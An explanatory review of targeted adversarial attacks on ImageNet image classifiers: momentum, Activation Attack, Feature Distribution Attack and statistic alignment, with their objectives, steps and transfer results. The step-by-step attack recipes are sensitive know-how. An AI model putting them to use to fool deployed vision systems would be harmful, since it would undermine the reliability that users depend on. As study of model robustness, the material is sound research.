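# Targeted adversarial attacks that imitate the features of the target class, and what their transfer between networks shows

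## Targeted attacks and why they seldom transfer

A targeted adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a classifier assigns it to a specific wrong class chosen by the attacker. For example, a photograph of a dog still looks like the same dog to a person, but the classifier labels it "parachute". This almost always works when the attacker has a full copy of the classifier. It is much harder when the attacker has to make the image using a different classifier and rely on transfer, which means that the attacked network gives the same wrong answer. Attacks that aim for any wrong answer often transfer, but targeted attacks rarely do, and much of the work on them since 2016 has tried to explain why and raise the transfer rate.

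### What a classifier computes

The classifiers in these experiments are deep neural networks, which apply simple numerical operations in layers. Training on labelled photographs sets the networks' adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "goose" and "fire truck". The network receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The first layer computes a stack of grids from these values, and each later layer computes a new stack from the previous one. The stack that an intermediate layer produces for an image is the image's feature map at that layer.

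The last layer turns the final feature map into 1,000 numbers, one per class, which go by the name of logits. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, so it is a point in a space of about 150,000 dimensions. The network divides this space into regions, one for each class. These regions meet at decision boundaries, and an attack fools the network by moving an image across one of them.

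### Surrogate, victim and budget

An adversarial example is an image $x$ plus a perturbation $\delta$ that leaves the picture looking much the same to a person but makes the classifier get it wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. It is usually 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Many papers call such changes "imperceptible", which slightly overstates how hard they are to see.

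The surrogate model is the network that the attacker has in full, parameters included, and uses to make the perturbation. The victim model is the other network, the one that receives the finished image. The attacker cannot compute the victim's gradients, and in the pure transfer setting sends it no trial images either. (Many papers say "whitebox" and "blackbox" model for the same pair.)

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the class the attacker chose. The error rate is the share of perturbed images that the victim misclassifies, and the targeted success rate is the share that it assigns to the target class. Every targeted success is also an error, so the targeted success rate can never exceed the error rate.

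Papers do not always calculate transfer success over the same set of images. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a "fooling rate" calculated only over images that already fooled the surrogate. This can make an attack that often fails on its own surrogate look better than it is, because those failures are excluded.

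### One iterative attack, step by step

An iterative attack builds the perturbation for each image separately, in many small steps. The standard example is the momentum attack. Dong, Liao and colleagues introduced it in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) and used it to win both the targeted and the untargeted track of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Suppose the image $x$ shows a dog and the target class $y^*$ is "parachute". The attack starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats the following.

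1. Run the current image $x_t$ through the surrogate and compute the cross-entropy loss for the target class, $J = -\log p_{y^*}$. If the surrogate gives "parachute" a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. At a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. Making the loss small therefore means making the surrogate confident in "parachute".
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x J(x_t, y^*)$. For each of the 150,000 values this gives the direction and the rate at which the loss would change if that value went up a little. The calculation runs backwards through every layer and needs all the parameters, which is why the attacker must have a surrogate.
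3. Add the new gradient to a running total, $g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \nabla_x J / \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$. The division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past survives; Dong and colleagues use $\mu = 1$, which simply sums all the scaled gradients so far. This running total is the momentum.
4. Move every value by the same small amount $\alpha$ against the sign of the total: $x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$. Only the direction for each value counts here, whatever the size of its gradient.
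5. Clip. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the range of legal pixel values goes back inside it.

Ten steps of size 2 could move a value by 20 in one direction, so clipping is needed to keep the change within the budget of 16. The untargeted version differs only in steps 1 and 4, where it uses the loss for the true class and moves the image to increase that loss.

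Adding momentum to an iterative attack can improve transfer. Dong and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on Inception-v3 (the surrogate) and tested the images on its successor, Inception-v4 (the victim). A single large step fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the victim on 28.2%. Ten steps without momentum fooled the surrogate on every image but the victim on only 22.8%. Ten steps with momentum also fooled the surrogate on every image, and fooled the victim on 48.8%. They suggest that iteration without momentum "overfits" the surrogate by settling in a region of image space that is adversarial only for that network, and that momentum keeps the direction of the steps steadier, which helps the attack get past such regions.

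### How wide the gap is

Momentum improves the transfer of targeted attacks far less than that of untargeted ones. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) ran the targeted momentum attack on ResNet-50 and tested the perturbed images on DenseNet-121, which has a different design but was trained on the same ImageNet photographs. They took 15,000 images that both networks classify correctly and attacked each towards five random target classes, making 75,000 attacks, with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16. Of the perturbed images, DenseNet-121 misclassified 44.7% and assigned 3.0% to the target class.

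Both numbers come from the same images. The attack clearly affected DenseNet-121, but only about one in fifteen of the images that the network got wrong were classified as the target. The 3.0% targeted success rate is still far above the roughly 0.04% expected if the errors had fallen evenly over the 999 wrong classes, so a little information about the target does transfer between networks. Across the eight pairs of networks in the same experiment, the error rate ranged from 41.4% to 58.5% and targeted success from 0.1% to 5.5%. Targeted success was highest from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, two networks of the same family, and lowest from ResNet-50 to the small network MobileNetv2, where the target class came up hardly more often than an even spread of errors would produce.

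Liu, Chen and colleagues were the first to look for targeted transfer on ImageNet, using 100 images and five networks, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). The network used to produce the targeted images gave them the target label 100% of the time. The other four did so 0% to 4% of the time, and larger perturbations did not help. Untargeted images with perturbations of about the same size fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. In the organisers' report on the 2017 contest, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a competing team, Yao Zhao, Yuzhe Zhao and colleagues, also reported that targeted images built on one model lowered the accuracy of others but were almost never given the target label.

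Targeted attacks transfer better when they are optimised against several surrogates at once. When Liu and colleagues optimised against four networks together, a held-out fifth gave the target label for 11% to 46% of images, though the perturbations were visibly larger. Dong and colleagues considered a single surrogate inadequate for targeted attacks on ImageNet, so they used six and a perturbation budget of 48, three times the usual one. Even so, held-out networks with ordinary training gave the target label for only 11.4% to 17.6% of images.

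### The usual diagnosis

Attacks that aim for any wrong label transfer more readily than attacks that aim for a particular one, such as "parachute". The common explanation concerns the loss that guides the attack. The momentum attack follows the loss at the output layer, which falls whenever the surrogate's probability of "parachute" rises. The attack can raise that probability through features that most networks compute, or through the way this one network combines its features in the last few layers. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes noise from a standard attack as pointing towards the nearest decision boundary at the classification layer. On this explanation, targeted attacks seldom transfer because that boundary is specific to the surrogate and the victim's lies elsewhere.

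An untargeted attack can still succeed despite this because almost any route out of the dog region is enough, whereas a targeted attack has to move the image into one particular region out of 999.

Inkawhich and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 supports the diagnosis. They also measured, layer by layer, how much the momentum attack made the feature maps resemble those of the target class. The effect was strong in the last few layers of ResNet-50 and weak in the earlier ones, and it was slight at every depth of DenseNet-121. The perturbation had changed the surrogate's classification without much changing the features in its earlier layers.

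Liu and colleagues took one photograph of an anemone fish and plotted how five networks classified the images on a flat slice of image space around it. The region classified correctly had nearly the same border for all five networks, which fits the easy transfer of untargeted attacks. Beyond that border, the networks differed in which wrong class came next. No network's slice contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most possible target classes did not appear in it. Because the plot uses a single photograph and a slice that follows one network's gradient, it is more an illustration of the diagnosis than a test of it.

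Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular to each other. This alone doesn't explain why targeted attacks seldom transfer, because untargeted attacks do transfer between the same networks. Nearly perpendicular gradients can also still be related. Two random directions in 150,000 dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.02, which looks like zero in a table, would be far above chance.

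Researchers disagree mainly about whether the output layer is the wrong place to attack from or attackers have merely used it badly. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020) attributes the failure to the optimisation. The gradient shrinks as the attack proceeds, because the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit is $p_{y^*} - 1$, which goes to zero as the surrogate becomes confident. Successive steps also become too alike, and the image gets close to the target class without moving far enough from its true one. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, attribute the failure to stopping after a few steps, and get surprisingly strong transfer with a simple loss on the target logit and hundreds of steps. If they are right, the 3.0% is largely due to running only ten steps with a poor loss. *RaPA* (2025) traces the failure to perturbations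 that rely on a tiny subset of the surrogate's parameters. This is also overfitting, but to the surrogate's weights rather than its decision boundaries.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) still held this diagnosis in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, concluding from a large benchmark that changing intermediate features "consistently outperforms" working on the final logits. Their figures only partly support this. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, an attack that mixes in feature maps from other images averaged 37.7% targeted success over 13 test models and defences, including the surrogate, against 14.8% for the logit attack. But another method, which fine-tunes the image in feature space, averaged 13.3%, slightly below the logit attack.

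The diagnosis is best treated as a hypothesis that experiments can test. If it is correct, an attack on a middle layer should transfer better than an attack on the output layer at the same perturbation budget, even when the output-layer attack gets enough steps and a sensible loss. The advantage should be greatest at layers where different networks compute similar features.

One way to act on the hypothesis is to change the image until its feature map at a middle layer resembles those that real images of the target class produce. If networks trained on the same data build similar features at that depth, the victim's later layers should then also classify the image as "parachute", even if they process the features differently. The other way is to train a second network, a perturbation generator, on many images to add the target class's features to any photograph in a single forward pass. *Everywhere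 Attack* (2025) classes both approaches as resource-intensive because the attacker must first train a classifier or a generator for the target class on additional data.

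## Modelling what a class looks like at one layer of a network

To imitate a class in the middle of a network, an attacker needs some description of what the class looks like there. Suppose the attacker runs every parachute photograph in the ImageNet training set through the surrogate as far as layer $l$. Each photograph yields a feature map $f_l(x)$, a list of perhaps 200,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The points form a cloud, dense where ordinary parachutes fall and thin towards the edges. This cloud is the class feature distribution of "parachute" at layer $l$. It is written $p(f_l(x) \mid y = c)$, a density that gives how common a feature map is among images of class $c$.

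The feature map of a single parachute photograph is only one point in the cloud, and it contains a good deal of information specific to that photograph, such as the position of the canopy and the colour of the sky. The surrogate computes its output probability for "parachute" after its later layers have combined the features in their own way. This probability measures how strongly the image is classified as "parachute" relative to the other 999 classes, so an image can score very high without having features like those of an ordinary parachute at any layer.

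### Aiming at one image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* that a small perturbation can make an image copy another image's features. They took a source image and a "guide" image from another class. Without changing any pixel value of the source by more than 10, they searched for the image whose features at one layer were closest to the guide's. The search used no labels, yet the attacked network gave the resulting images the guide's label at least 95% of the time. Other networks misclassified 54% of these images on average but seldom gave them the guide's label.

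They also ran the search on a network with random weights, which had learned no classes. At two of the three layers they compared, the features came about as close to the guide's as they did in the trained network. A good match on the surrogate is therefore weak evidence that the attack has captured anything about a class.

The Activation Attack tried to make such images transfer. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, kept the momentum attack's update rule and replaced its loss. In place of the cross-entropy at the output, the attack minimises the Euclidean distance between the feature maps of the source image $I_s$ and a target image $I_t$ at layer $L$:

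$$J_{AA}(I_t, I_s) = \lVert f_L(I_t) - f_L(I_s) \rVert_2$$

The target image comes from a small library of 20 random photographs for each ImageNet class. For each source image, the attack uses the photograph of the target class whose features are furthest from the source's. For the attack to transfer, the direction from the source class to the target class, such as from "dog" to "parachute", must be roughly the same in the victim's feature space as in the surrogate's.

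The attack worked well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With DenseNet-121 as surrogate, ResNet-50 as victim and a perturbation budget of about 18, the targeted success rate was 75.13%, against 42.53% for the momentum attack. On ImageNet, with the same pair of designs, it was 2.57% against 2.25%. The error rate rose from 47.75% to 80.58%, but only about one in thirty of the misclassified images landed in the target class.

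The attack also usually failed on its own surrogate, DenseNet-121. ResNet-50 assigned the target class to 2.57% of all images, and to 8.63% of the images for which DenseNet-121 did so. DenseNet-121 can therefore have assigned the target class to at most about 30% of all images.

A single target image is an unreliable aim for an attack. Inkawhich and colleagues measured how far apart the classes lay at each depth of the ImageNet network and found no layer where they separated well. One parachute photograph may therefore sit among images of other classes, and moving towards it may not lead into a large region of parachutes. They suggested aiming at the centre of many target images instead.

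Euclidean distance has a different weakness. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, point out that feature maps keep the layout of the image, and that Euclidean distance compares them position by position. If the source shows a cat on the left and the target class is "dog", the furthest target photograph will tend to have the dog on the right. The attack then uses part of its small budget to move features across the image, which does not make the cat more like a dog.

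### Learning the class from many images

In 2020 Inkawhich and colleagues introduced the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), which replaces the single target image with a model of the whole class. For a chosen layer $l$ and class $c$, they train an auxiliary classifier $g_{l,c}$ that takes the feature map of an image and estimates $p(y = c \mid f_l(x))$, the probability that an image with these features belongs to class $c$. They train it on images from the whole ImageNet training set and keep the surrogate's parameters fixed.

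Every auxiliary classifier has two hidden layers of 200 units and a single output. Its input is the full feature map, which at the ResNet-50 layer that worked best has 1,024 channels of 14 by 14 values, or about 200,000 numbers. Connecting these to the first hidden layer takes about 40 million weights, more than ResNet-50 has in total.

The attack cuts the surrogate off after layer $l$ and attaches the auxiliary classifier for the target class in place of the remaining layers. Gradients can now run from the classifier's output back to the pixels without touching the surrogate's own output layer. The plain version of FDA looks for the perturbation that makes the classifier most confident:

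$$\max_{\delta}\; p(y = y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta))$$

A variant called FDA+ms (for "minimise source") also lowers the probability of the image's true class, $y_{src}$, and so needs an auxiliary classifier for that class as well:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \lambda\, p(y = y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta)) - (1-\lambda)\, p(y = y_{src} \mid f_l(x+\delta))$$

Inkawhich and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.8$. Suppose an attack is turning an image of a dog into a parachute, and at the start the parachute classifier gives 0.1 and the dog classifier 0.9. The objective is $0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = -0.10$. If the attack raises the parachute probability to 0.9 and lowers the dog probability to 0.2, the objective becomes $0.8 \times 0.9 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The target term contributes 0.64 of the 0.78 gain and the source term 0.14, so the attack still mainly moves the image towards the target class.

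FDA+fd (for "feature disruption") needs no classifier for the true class. It rewards any change in the feature map, measured relative to the original map's size:

$$\max_{\delta}\; p(y = y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta)) + \eta\, \frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert_2}$$

Here $\eta$ is one millionth. Even a perturbation that changed the feature map by as much as its original size would add only 0.000001 to the objective, so it is odd that a term this small should matter. Inkawhich and colleagues include it because they want the image to move far from its starting point as well as towards the target.

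The target term is also a cross-entropy loss, so its gradient shrinks as the auxiliary classifier grows more confident, just as the momentum attack's gradient does at the output layer. Each step divides the gradient by its own size, which amplifies whatever remains. The disruption term therefore probably steers the attack only once the classifier is confident, when the version without it has little gradient left to follow.

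The attack takes ten steps with the momentum rule, whatever the objective. Each step moves every pixel value by a tenth of the budget, or 1.6 for a budget of 16, so the ten steps can use the full budget but cannot exceed it.

### What the auxiliary classifiers bought, and what they cost

Training a classifier for every class takes a lot of computation, so Inkawhich and colleagues first used ten classes to find the best layer of each surrogate. They then trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes at one layer of DenseNet-121 and one of ResNet-50, both well past the middle of the network. The test used ImageNet validation images that surrogate and victim both classified correctly, a random target class for each image, and a budget of 16. The targeted success rates below are averages over four random samples of 10,000 images, and vary by less than one percentage point between samples. Projected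 gradient descent is the plain iterative attack, without momentum, from a random starting point.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Momentum attack | 2.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| FDA | 18.1% | 15.5% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| FDA+ms | 23.4% | 21.7% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
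| FDA+fd | 30.9% | 29.0% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the best variant reached the target about fourteen times as often as the momentum attack. The ranking of the variants depends on the metric. On that pair, FDA+ms had a higher error rate than FDA+fd (91.9% against 81.7%), but fewer of its errors fell in the target class. Pushing an image out of its own class evidently does more to make the victim model misclassify it than to steer it to the target class.

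The baselines were weak because they also ran for only ten steps and used the cross-entropy loss, which Zhao and colleagues blame for much of the failure of targeted transfer. We therefore cannot tell from the table how much of the gain came from the class model and how much from avoiding a bad loss. Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps in their 2026 benchmark, but tested neither FDA nor the Activation Attack. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the highest average in their targeted tables was 56.6%, from L2T, a method that alters the image before each gradient calculation and does not target the features. Newer methods have therefore overtaken the 2020 figures, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the victim models differ.

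FDA's success also depended heavily on the surrogate. In the ten-class experiment, the best attack averaged 34% targeted success from DenseNet-121, 18% from ResNet-50 and 2.3% from VGG19, an older design without the shortcut connections of the other two. Inkawhich and colleagues did not use VGG19 as a surrogate in the 1,000-class test. As a victim, VGG19 was about as easy to fool as ResNet-50, and attacks from DenseNet-121 reached 29.0% targeted success on it.

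Their proposed explanation is how well each network separates its classes. For a given image, they counted the small FDA steps needed before an auxiliary classifier reached 99.9% confidence, once for the image's own class and once for a different class. A larger difference means better separated classes. VGG19's classes were much less separated than those of the other networks, so a perturbation that raises the score for "parachute" may also raise the scores for several neighbouring classes. This fits the reason given in the Activation Attack paper for that attack's poor ImageNet result, though three networks are too few to establish a rule.

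The ten-class experiment covered 38 layers across the three networks, which required 380 auxiliary classifiers. Covering all 1,000 classes would take 38,000. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that a real attacker would care about only a few target classes, and FDA and FDA+fd then need just one classifier per target class, at one good layer. FDA+ms needs another for each source class. All three attacks also need labelled images from many classes, from data similar to the victim's training data. The momentum attack needs no such images, and the Activation Attack needs only a few photographs of the target class.

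### Matching statistics without training anything

Gao and colleagues wanted to keep the feature-space aim but drop both the auxiliary classifiers and the position-by-position comparison. They treat a feature map with $N$ channels and $M$ positions as an unordered collection of $M$ vectors of length $N$, one per position. Let $s_1, \dots, s_M$ be the vectors of the perturbed image and $t_1, \dots, t_M$ those of the target photograph.

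Their Pair-wise Alignment Attack asks whether the two bags could be samples from the same distribution. It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistic for comparing two samples, and then minimises it:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, s_j) + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i, t_j) - \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, t_j)$$

The kernel $k$ scores how alike two vectors are. The first two sums measure how alike the vectors are within each image, and the last measures how alike they are between the two images. If the two bags of vectors match, the terms cancel. The sums compare every pair of vectors regardless of position, so moving a dog from left to right leaves the result unchanged. Gao and colleagues tried linear, Gaussian and polynomial kernels, and the polynomial kernel $k(s,t) = (s^\top t)^2$ worked best.

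Their Global-wise Alignment Attack is simpler. For each channel it takes the mean and the variance of the values over all positions, and it minimises the differences between the two images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert + \lVert \sigma_S - \sigma_T \rVert$$

Gao and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images that all four of their networks classified correctly, using 20 momentum steps, a perturbation budget of about 18 and random target classes. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the targeted success rate was 1.78% for the Activation Attack, 2.44% for the momentum attack, 4.22% for global alignment and 6.08% for pair-wise alignment with the polynomial kernel. The highest rate for any pair of networks was 7.36%, from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. With VGG19 as the surrogate, the momentum attack did slightly better than every feature method on all three victim networks. Polynomial pair-wise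 alignment did better on all three only when they counted just the images that VGG19 had assigned to the target class.

Gao and colleagues did not run FDA, but their results can be roughly compared with those of the FDA experiment because the momentum baselines from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 are close, at 2.44% and 2.2% respectively. Statistic alignment gains a few percentage points over the momentum attack, while FDA+fd gains nearly thirty. The most likely reason for the gap is that Gao and colleagues still aim at one photograph. They choose it from a gallery of 20 per class, again taking the one furthest from the source, but by their own measure. Ignoring position removes one incidental feature of that photograph, but the attack still imitates its lighting and background.

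Success also depends heavily on how far away the target class is. Gao and colleagues ranked the classes for each image by the surrogate's confidence and aimed at a particular rank. When the target was the second most likely class, pair-wise alignment, which works on the features, succeeded 37.98% of the time from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, while the momentum attack, which works on the output layer, succeeded 52.78% of the time. At rank 100, pair-wise alignment did better, with 11.2% against 5.24%, and at rank 500 it led by 5.12% to 0.88%. The feature attack therefore has an advantage only when the target is more distant than a near neighbour, such as another breed of dog.

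The polynomial kernel also appears in style transfer, where a program repaints a photograph in the manner of, say, a Van Gogh. The program does this by matching the Gram matrix of a feature map, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active together across the image. Li, Wang and colleagues proved in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) that matching Gram matrices is the same as minimising the maximum mean discrepancy with a second-order polynomial kernel. This follows from writing $(s^\top t)^2$ as the inner product of the matrices $ss^\top$ and $tt^\top$. Averaging $ss^\top$ over all positions gives the Gram matrix, up to a constant, and the discrepancy is the squared distance between the two images' averages.

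So the best version of statistic alignment gives the dog photograph the "style" of one parachute photograph at layer $l$. Texture and colour help a network recognise a class, but matching them to one photograph falls short of modelling the class. Second-order statistics are also the same for a set of features and its negation, as *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) notes, because $(s^\top t)^2$ is the same for $t$ and $-t$. This does no harm at layers whose values are never negative, but some layers do have negative values.

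### A score is not a density

FDA has the better claim to model a class, because its classifiers learn from many images. But what they learn is easy to misdescribe. Gu and colleagues, in their survey, write that FDA maximises the probability that the adversarial example "originates from a specific class's feature distribution", and the paper that introduced FDA uses similar words. An auxiliary classifier estimates something else. Write $h$ for the feature map $f_l(x)$. The classifier gives $p(y = c \mid h)$, the chance that an image with features $h$ is a parachute. The class feature distribution is $p(h \mid y = c)$, the chance that a parachute has features $h$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

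$$p(y = c \mid h) = \frac{p(h \mid y = c)\; p(y = c)}{p(h)}$$

The denominator $p(h)$ measures how common the features are among images of all kinds. A feature map that is very rare among parachute images can still score near 1 if it is even rarer among all other images.

A classifier can give a higher score to a feature value that is rare in a class than to a typical one, as a made-up case with a single feature shows. Suppose the feature $h$ is normally distributed with a mean of 2 for parachutes and 0 for all other images, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and suppose the two kinds of image are equally common. The best possible classifier then outputs $1/(1 + e^{-(2h-2)})$. At $h = 2$, the most common value for parachutes, the score is 0.88. At $h = 6$ it is 0.99995, although among parachutes a value of 6 is about 3,000 times rarer than a value of 2. An attack that keeps increasing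 the score therefore pushes $h$ past the values typical of parachutes.

In a real network the problem may be worse. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers are almost always highly confident far from their training data. Such a network is made of linear pieces. Far enough out in any direction, no unit switches on or off, so the score for some class grows steadily with distance and its probability goes to 1. The result concerns points very far out, and a budget of 16 limits how far an attack can go. Still, the score itself does not penalise an attack for moving away from the data.

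Sabour and colleagues found that whether perturbed images have atypical features depends on how the images are made. Their feature-matched images lay among the features of natural images, and no test they tried identified them as outliers. Images optimised directly for a wrong label were not close to their nearest neighbours in the class, and a model of the natural features around those neighbours fitted them badly.

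*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the last convolutional layer, the great majority of the adversarial images in that study had features close to those of real images from the target class. But closeness on average is a lenient test. The centre of a class's features is nearer to those features, on average, than they are to one another, and in a space of many dimensions almost none of them lie near the centre. An adversarial image can therefore pass this test without having features like those of any real image in the class.

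Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, think that the difference between score and density explains much of the failure to transfer. Different networks agree about images that resemble their training data, they argue, so a targeted attack should move the image into the distribution of the target class, and the gradient it needs is that of $\log p(x \mid y)$. Taking logarithms and gradients in Bayes' rule, here for the image itself, shows what an ordinary attack follows instead:

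$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The last term pushes the image away from whatever is common among images in general.

Nobody can compute the true density of parachute photographs, so Zhu and colleagues retrain the surrogate to bring its ordinary gradient closer to the density's. They penalise the average squared difference between the two gradients. Integration by parts removes the unknown density and leaves two terms that depend only on the surrogate: the squared size of its gradient and the trace of its matrix of second derivatives. The retraining took 20 passes over ImageNet, at eight hours each on one graphics processor for ResNet-50. The usual iterative attack on the retrained surrogate then got a tree frog classified as corn by adding a visibly corn-like pattern to the image. They report targeted success rates up to 40% above the previous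 best. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the density, because one of the two terms penalises large gradients, which may well help transfer for reasons unrelated to any class.

The FDA results seem to count against the view that an attack must produce typical features to transfer. The disruption term in FDA+fd rewards distance from the original features in any direction, without favouring those of real parachutes, yet this variant transferred best on all four pairs. Sabour and colleagues' images had very typical features, but other networks seldom gave them the guide's label. One possible explanation is that the victim, also a classifier, responds to the same evidence for "parachute" over other classes that the auxiliary classifier learned, whether or not any real photograph would show so much of it. Inkawhich and colleagues' measurements cannot settle this, because they used only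 the scores of auxiliary classifiers to assess the perturbed features. The missing test is to compare FDA's feature maps with those of real target images, at the attacked layer of the surrogate and in the victim.

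## Which layers carry perturbations to other networks

The success of FDA depends heavily on the layer at which the attacker imitates the target class. Inkawhich and colleagues ran the attack at ten to fourteen depths in each of DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG19, using ten ImageNet classes, and tested the resulting images on the other two networks. Targeted success peaked at an intermediate layer and dropped towards the output. Attacks from early layers often made the other networks misclassify the image, but seldom as the target class.

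### Where the peak lies

The best layer for transfer in DenseNet-121 is the last one in the third of its four blocks, number 42 of 58. In ResNet-50 it is the 12th of 16 blocks, and in VGG19 the 14th of 19 layers with weights. The three networks have quite different designs, but the best layer in each is about three quarters of the way from input to output.

The layer of a surrogate that worked best against one victim also worked best against the other, and the curves for the two victims had the same shape. The Activation Attack had shown this pattern a year earlier. An attacker can therefore find the best layer by attacking one of their own networks from another, then use that layer against a network they cannot inspect.

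The evidence for this is limited. Each surrogate was tested against only two victim networks, and all three networks are convolutional (they scan the image with small filters) and were trained on the same photographs. The success rates held up in the 1,000-class test, but that test included only the layers that had transferred best earlier, so it does not show that they would still outperform the others.

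Untargeted feature attacks, which do not model a target class, can also become less successful when aimed at layers nearer the output. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that the success of one such attack grew with the depth of the layer it aimed at, up to a layer called Mix6a, and fell markedly beyond it.

### From features of the task to features of the model

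Inkawhich and colleagues hypothesize that the early and middle layers build up the features that the task and data require, such as those that distinguish a parachute from a goose. Any network trained well on the same photographs would need similar features. The remaining layers then adapt them to that particular network's way of classifying. On this hypothesis, the targeted success curve peaks at the transition from "task/data-specific" to "model-specific" features. An attack from an earlier layer would act on features that do not yet amount to a class, and an attack from a later layer would act on features that only the surrogate has.

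If the best layer reflects a property of the surrogate, it should not depend on the attacker's auxiliary classifier. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) repeated the search for the best layer using a classifier with far fewer weights, made of two small convolutional layers and one linear layer. ResNet-50's best layer stayed the same. DenseNet-121's moved from the last layer of the third block to the 18th of that block's 24, although the last layer was still among the candidates. The search used only 200 images, so part of the shift may be noise, but the best layer probably depends partly on how well a small classifier can use that layer's features.

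### Four measurements

Inkawhich and colleagues looked for signs of the passage in four measurements, all of which use the auxiliary classifiers.

Disruption is the amount by which a perturbation raises the target class's probability at one layer:

$$\text{disruption}_l = p(y = y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta)) - p(y = y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x))$$

If the parachute classifier at some layer gives a dog photograph a probability of 0.02 before the attack and 0.75 after it, the disruption at that layer is 0.73. Experimenters can measure disruption in both the surrogate and the victim if they have trained auxiliary classifiers for both. Attacks from early layers caused most of their disruption in early layers and less in later ones, so an image whose early features resemble a parachute's may not be classified as a parachute. Attacks from the last layers disrupted the surrogate's last layers most, but not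 necessarily the victim's. Attacks from the best layer caused high disruption throughout both networks. Attacks from VGG19 never caused more than about 40% disruption in any layer of a victim, while attacks from the other two surrogates reached about 80%.

This measurement supports half of the hypothesis. It compares two networks directly and shows that the changes a late-layer attack makes in the surrogate often have no counterpart in the victim. It is weaker evidence about which layer is best, because an image that the victim classifies as a parachute will almost certainly score high with the parachute classifiers in the victim's last layers. High disruption in those layers is therefore nearly the same thing as targeted success.

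Agreement with the final output is a measurement on the surrogate alone. For each image, Inkawhich and colleagues took the ten auxiliary classifiers' scores at a layer and the surrogate's logits for the same ten classes, and turned each list into probabilities with a softmax. They then computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With $q$ for the auxiliary probabilities and $p$ for the output's, it is

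$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Suppose there were only two classes and the output gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Auxiliary classifiers that gave the same probabilities would have a divergence of 0 from the output, and ones that gave 0.5 and 0.5 would have a divergence of 0.51. Averaged over 500 images, the auxiliary classifiers agreed poorly with the output in the early layers and well in the late ones. Agreement began to rise sharply just after the layer whose perturbations transferred best.

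Inkawhich and colleagues interpret the sharp rise in agreement as the point where the auxiliary classifiers begin to overfit the architecture. But the rise may only mean that the classes are getting easier to tell apart, because a trained network's output is mostly correct and any accurate classifier will tend to agree with it. Comparing the auxiliary classifiers on ResNet-50's late layers with the output of DenseNet-121 could separate the two explanations. If they agreed with it as closely as with ResNet-50's own output, there would be no sign of anything specific to ResNet-50.

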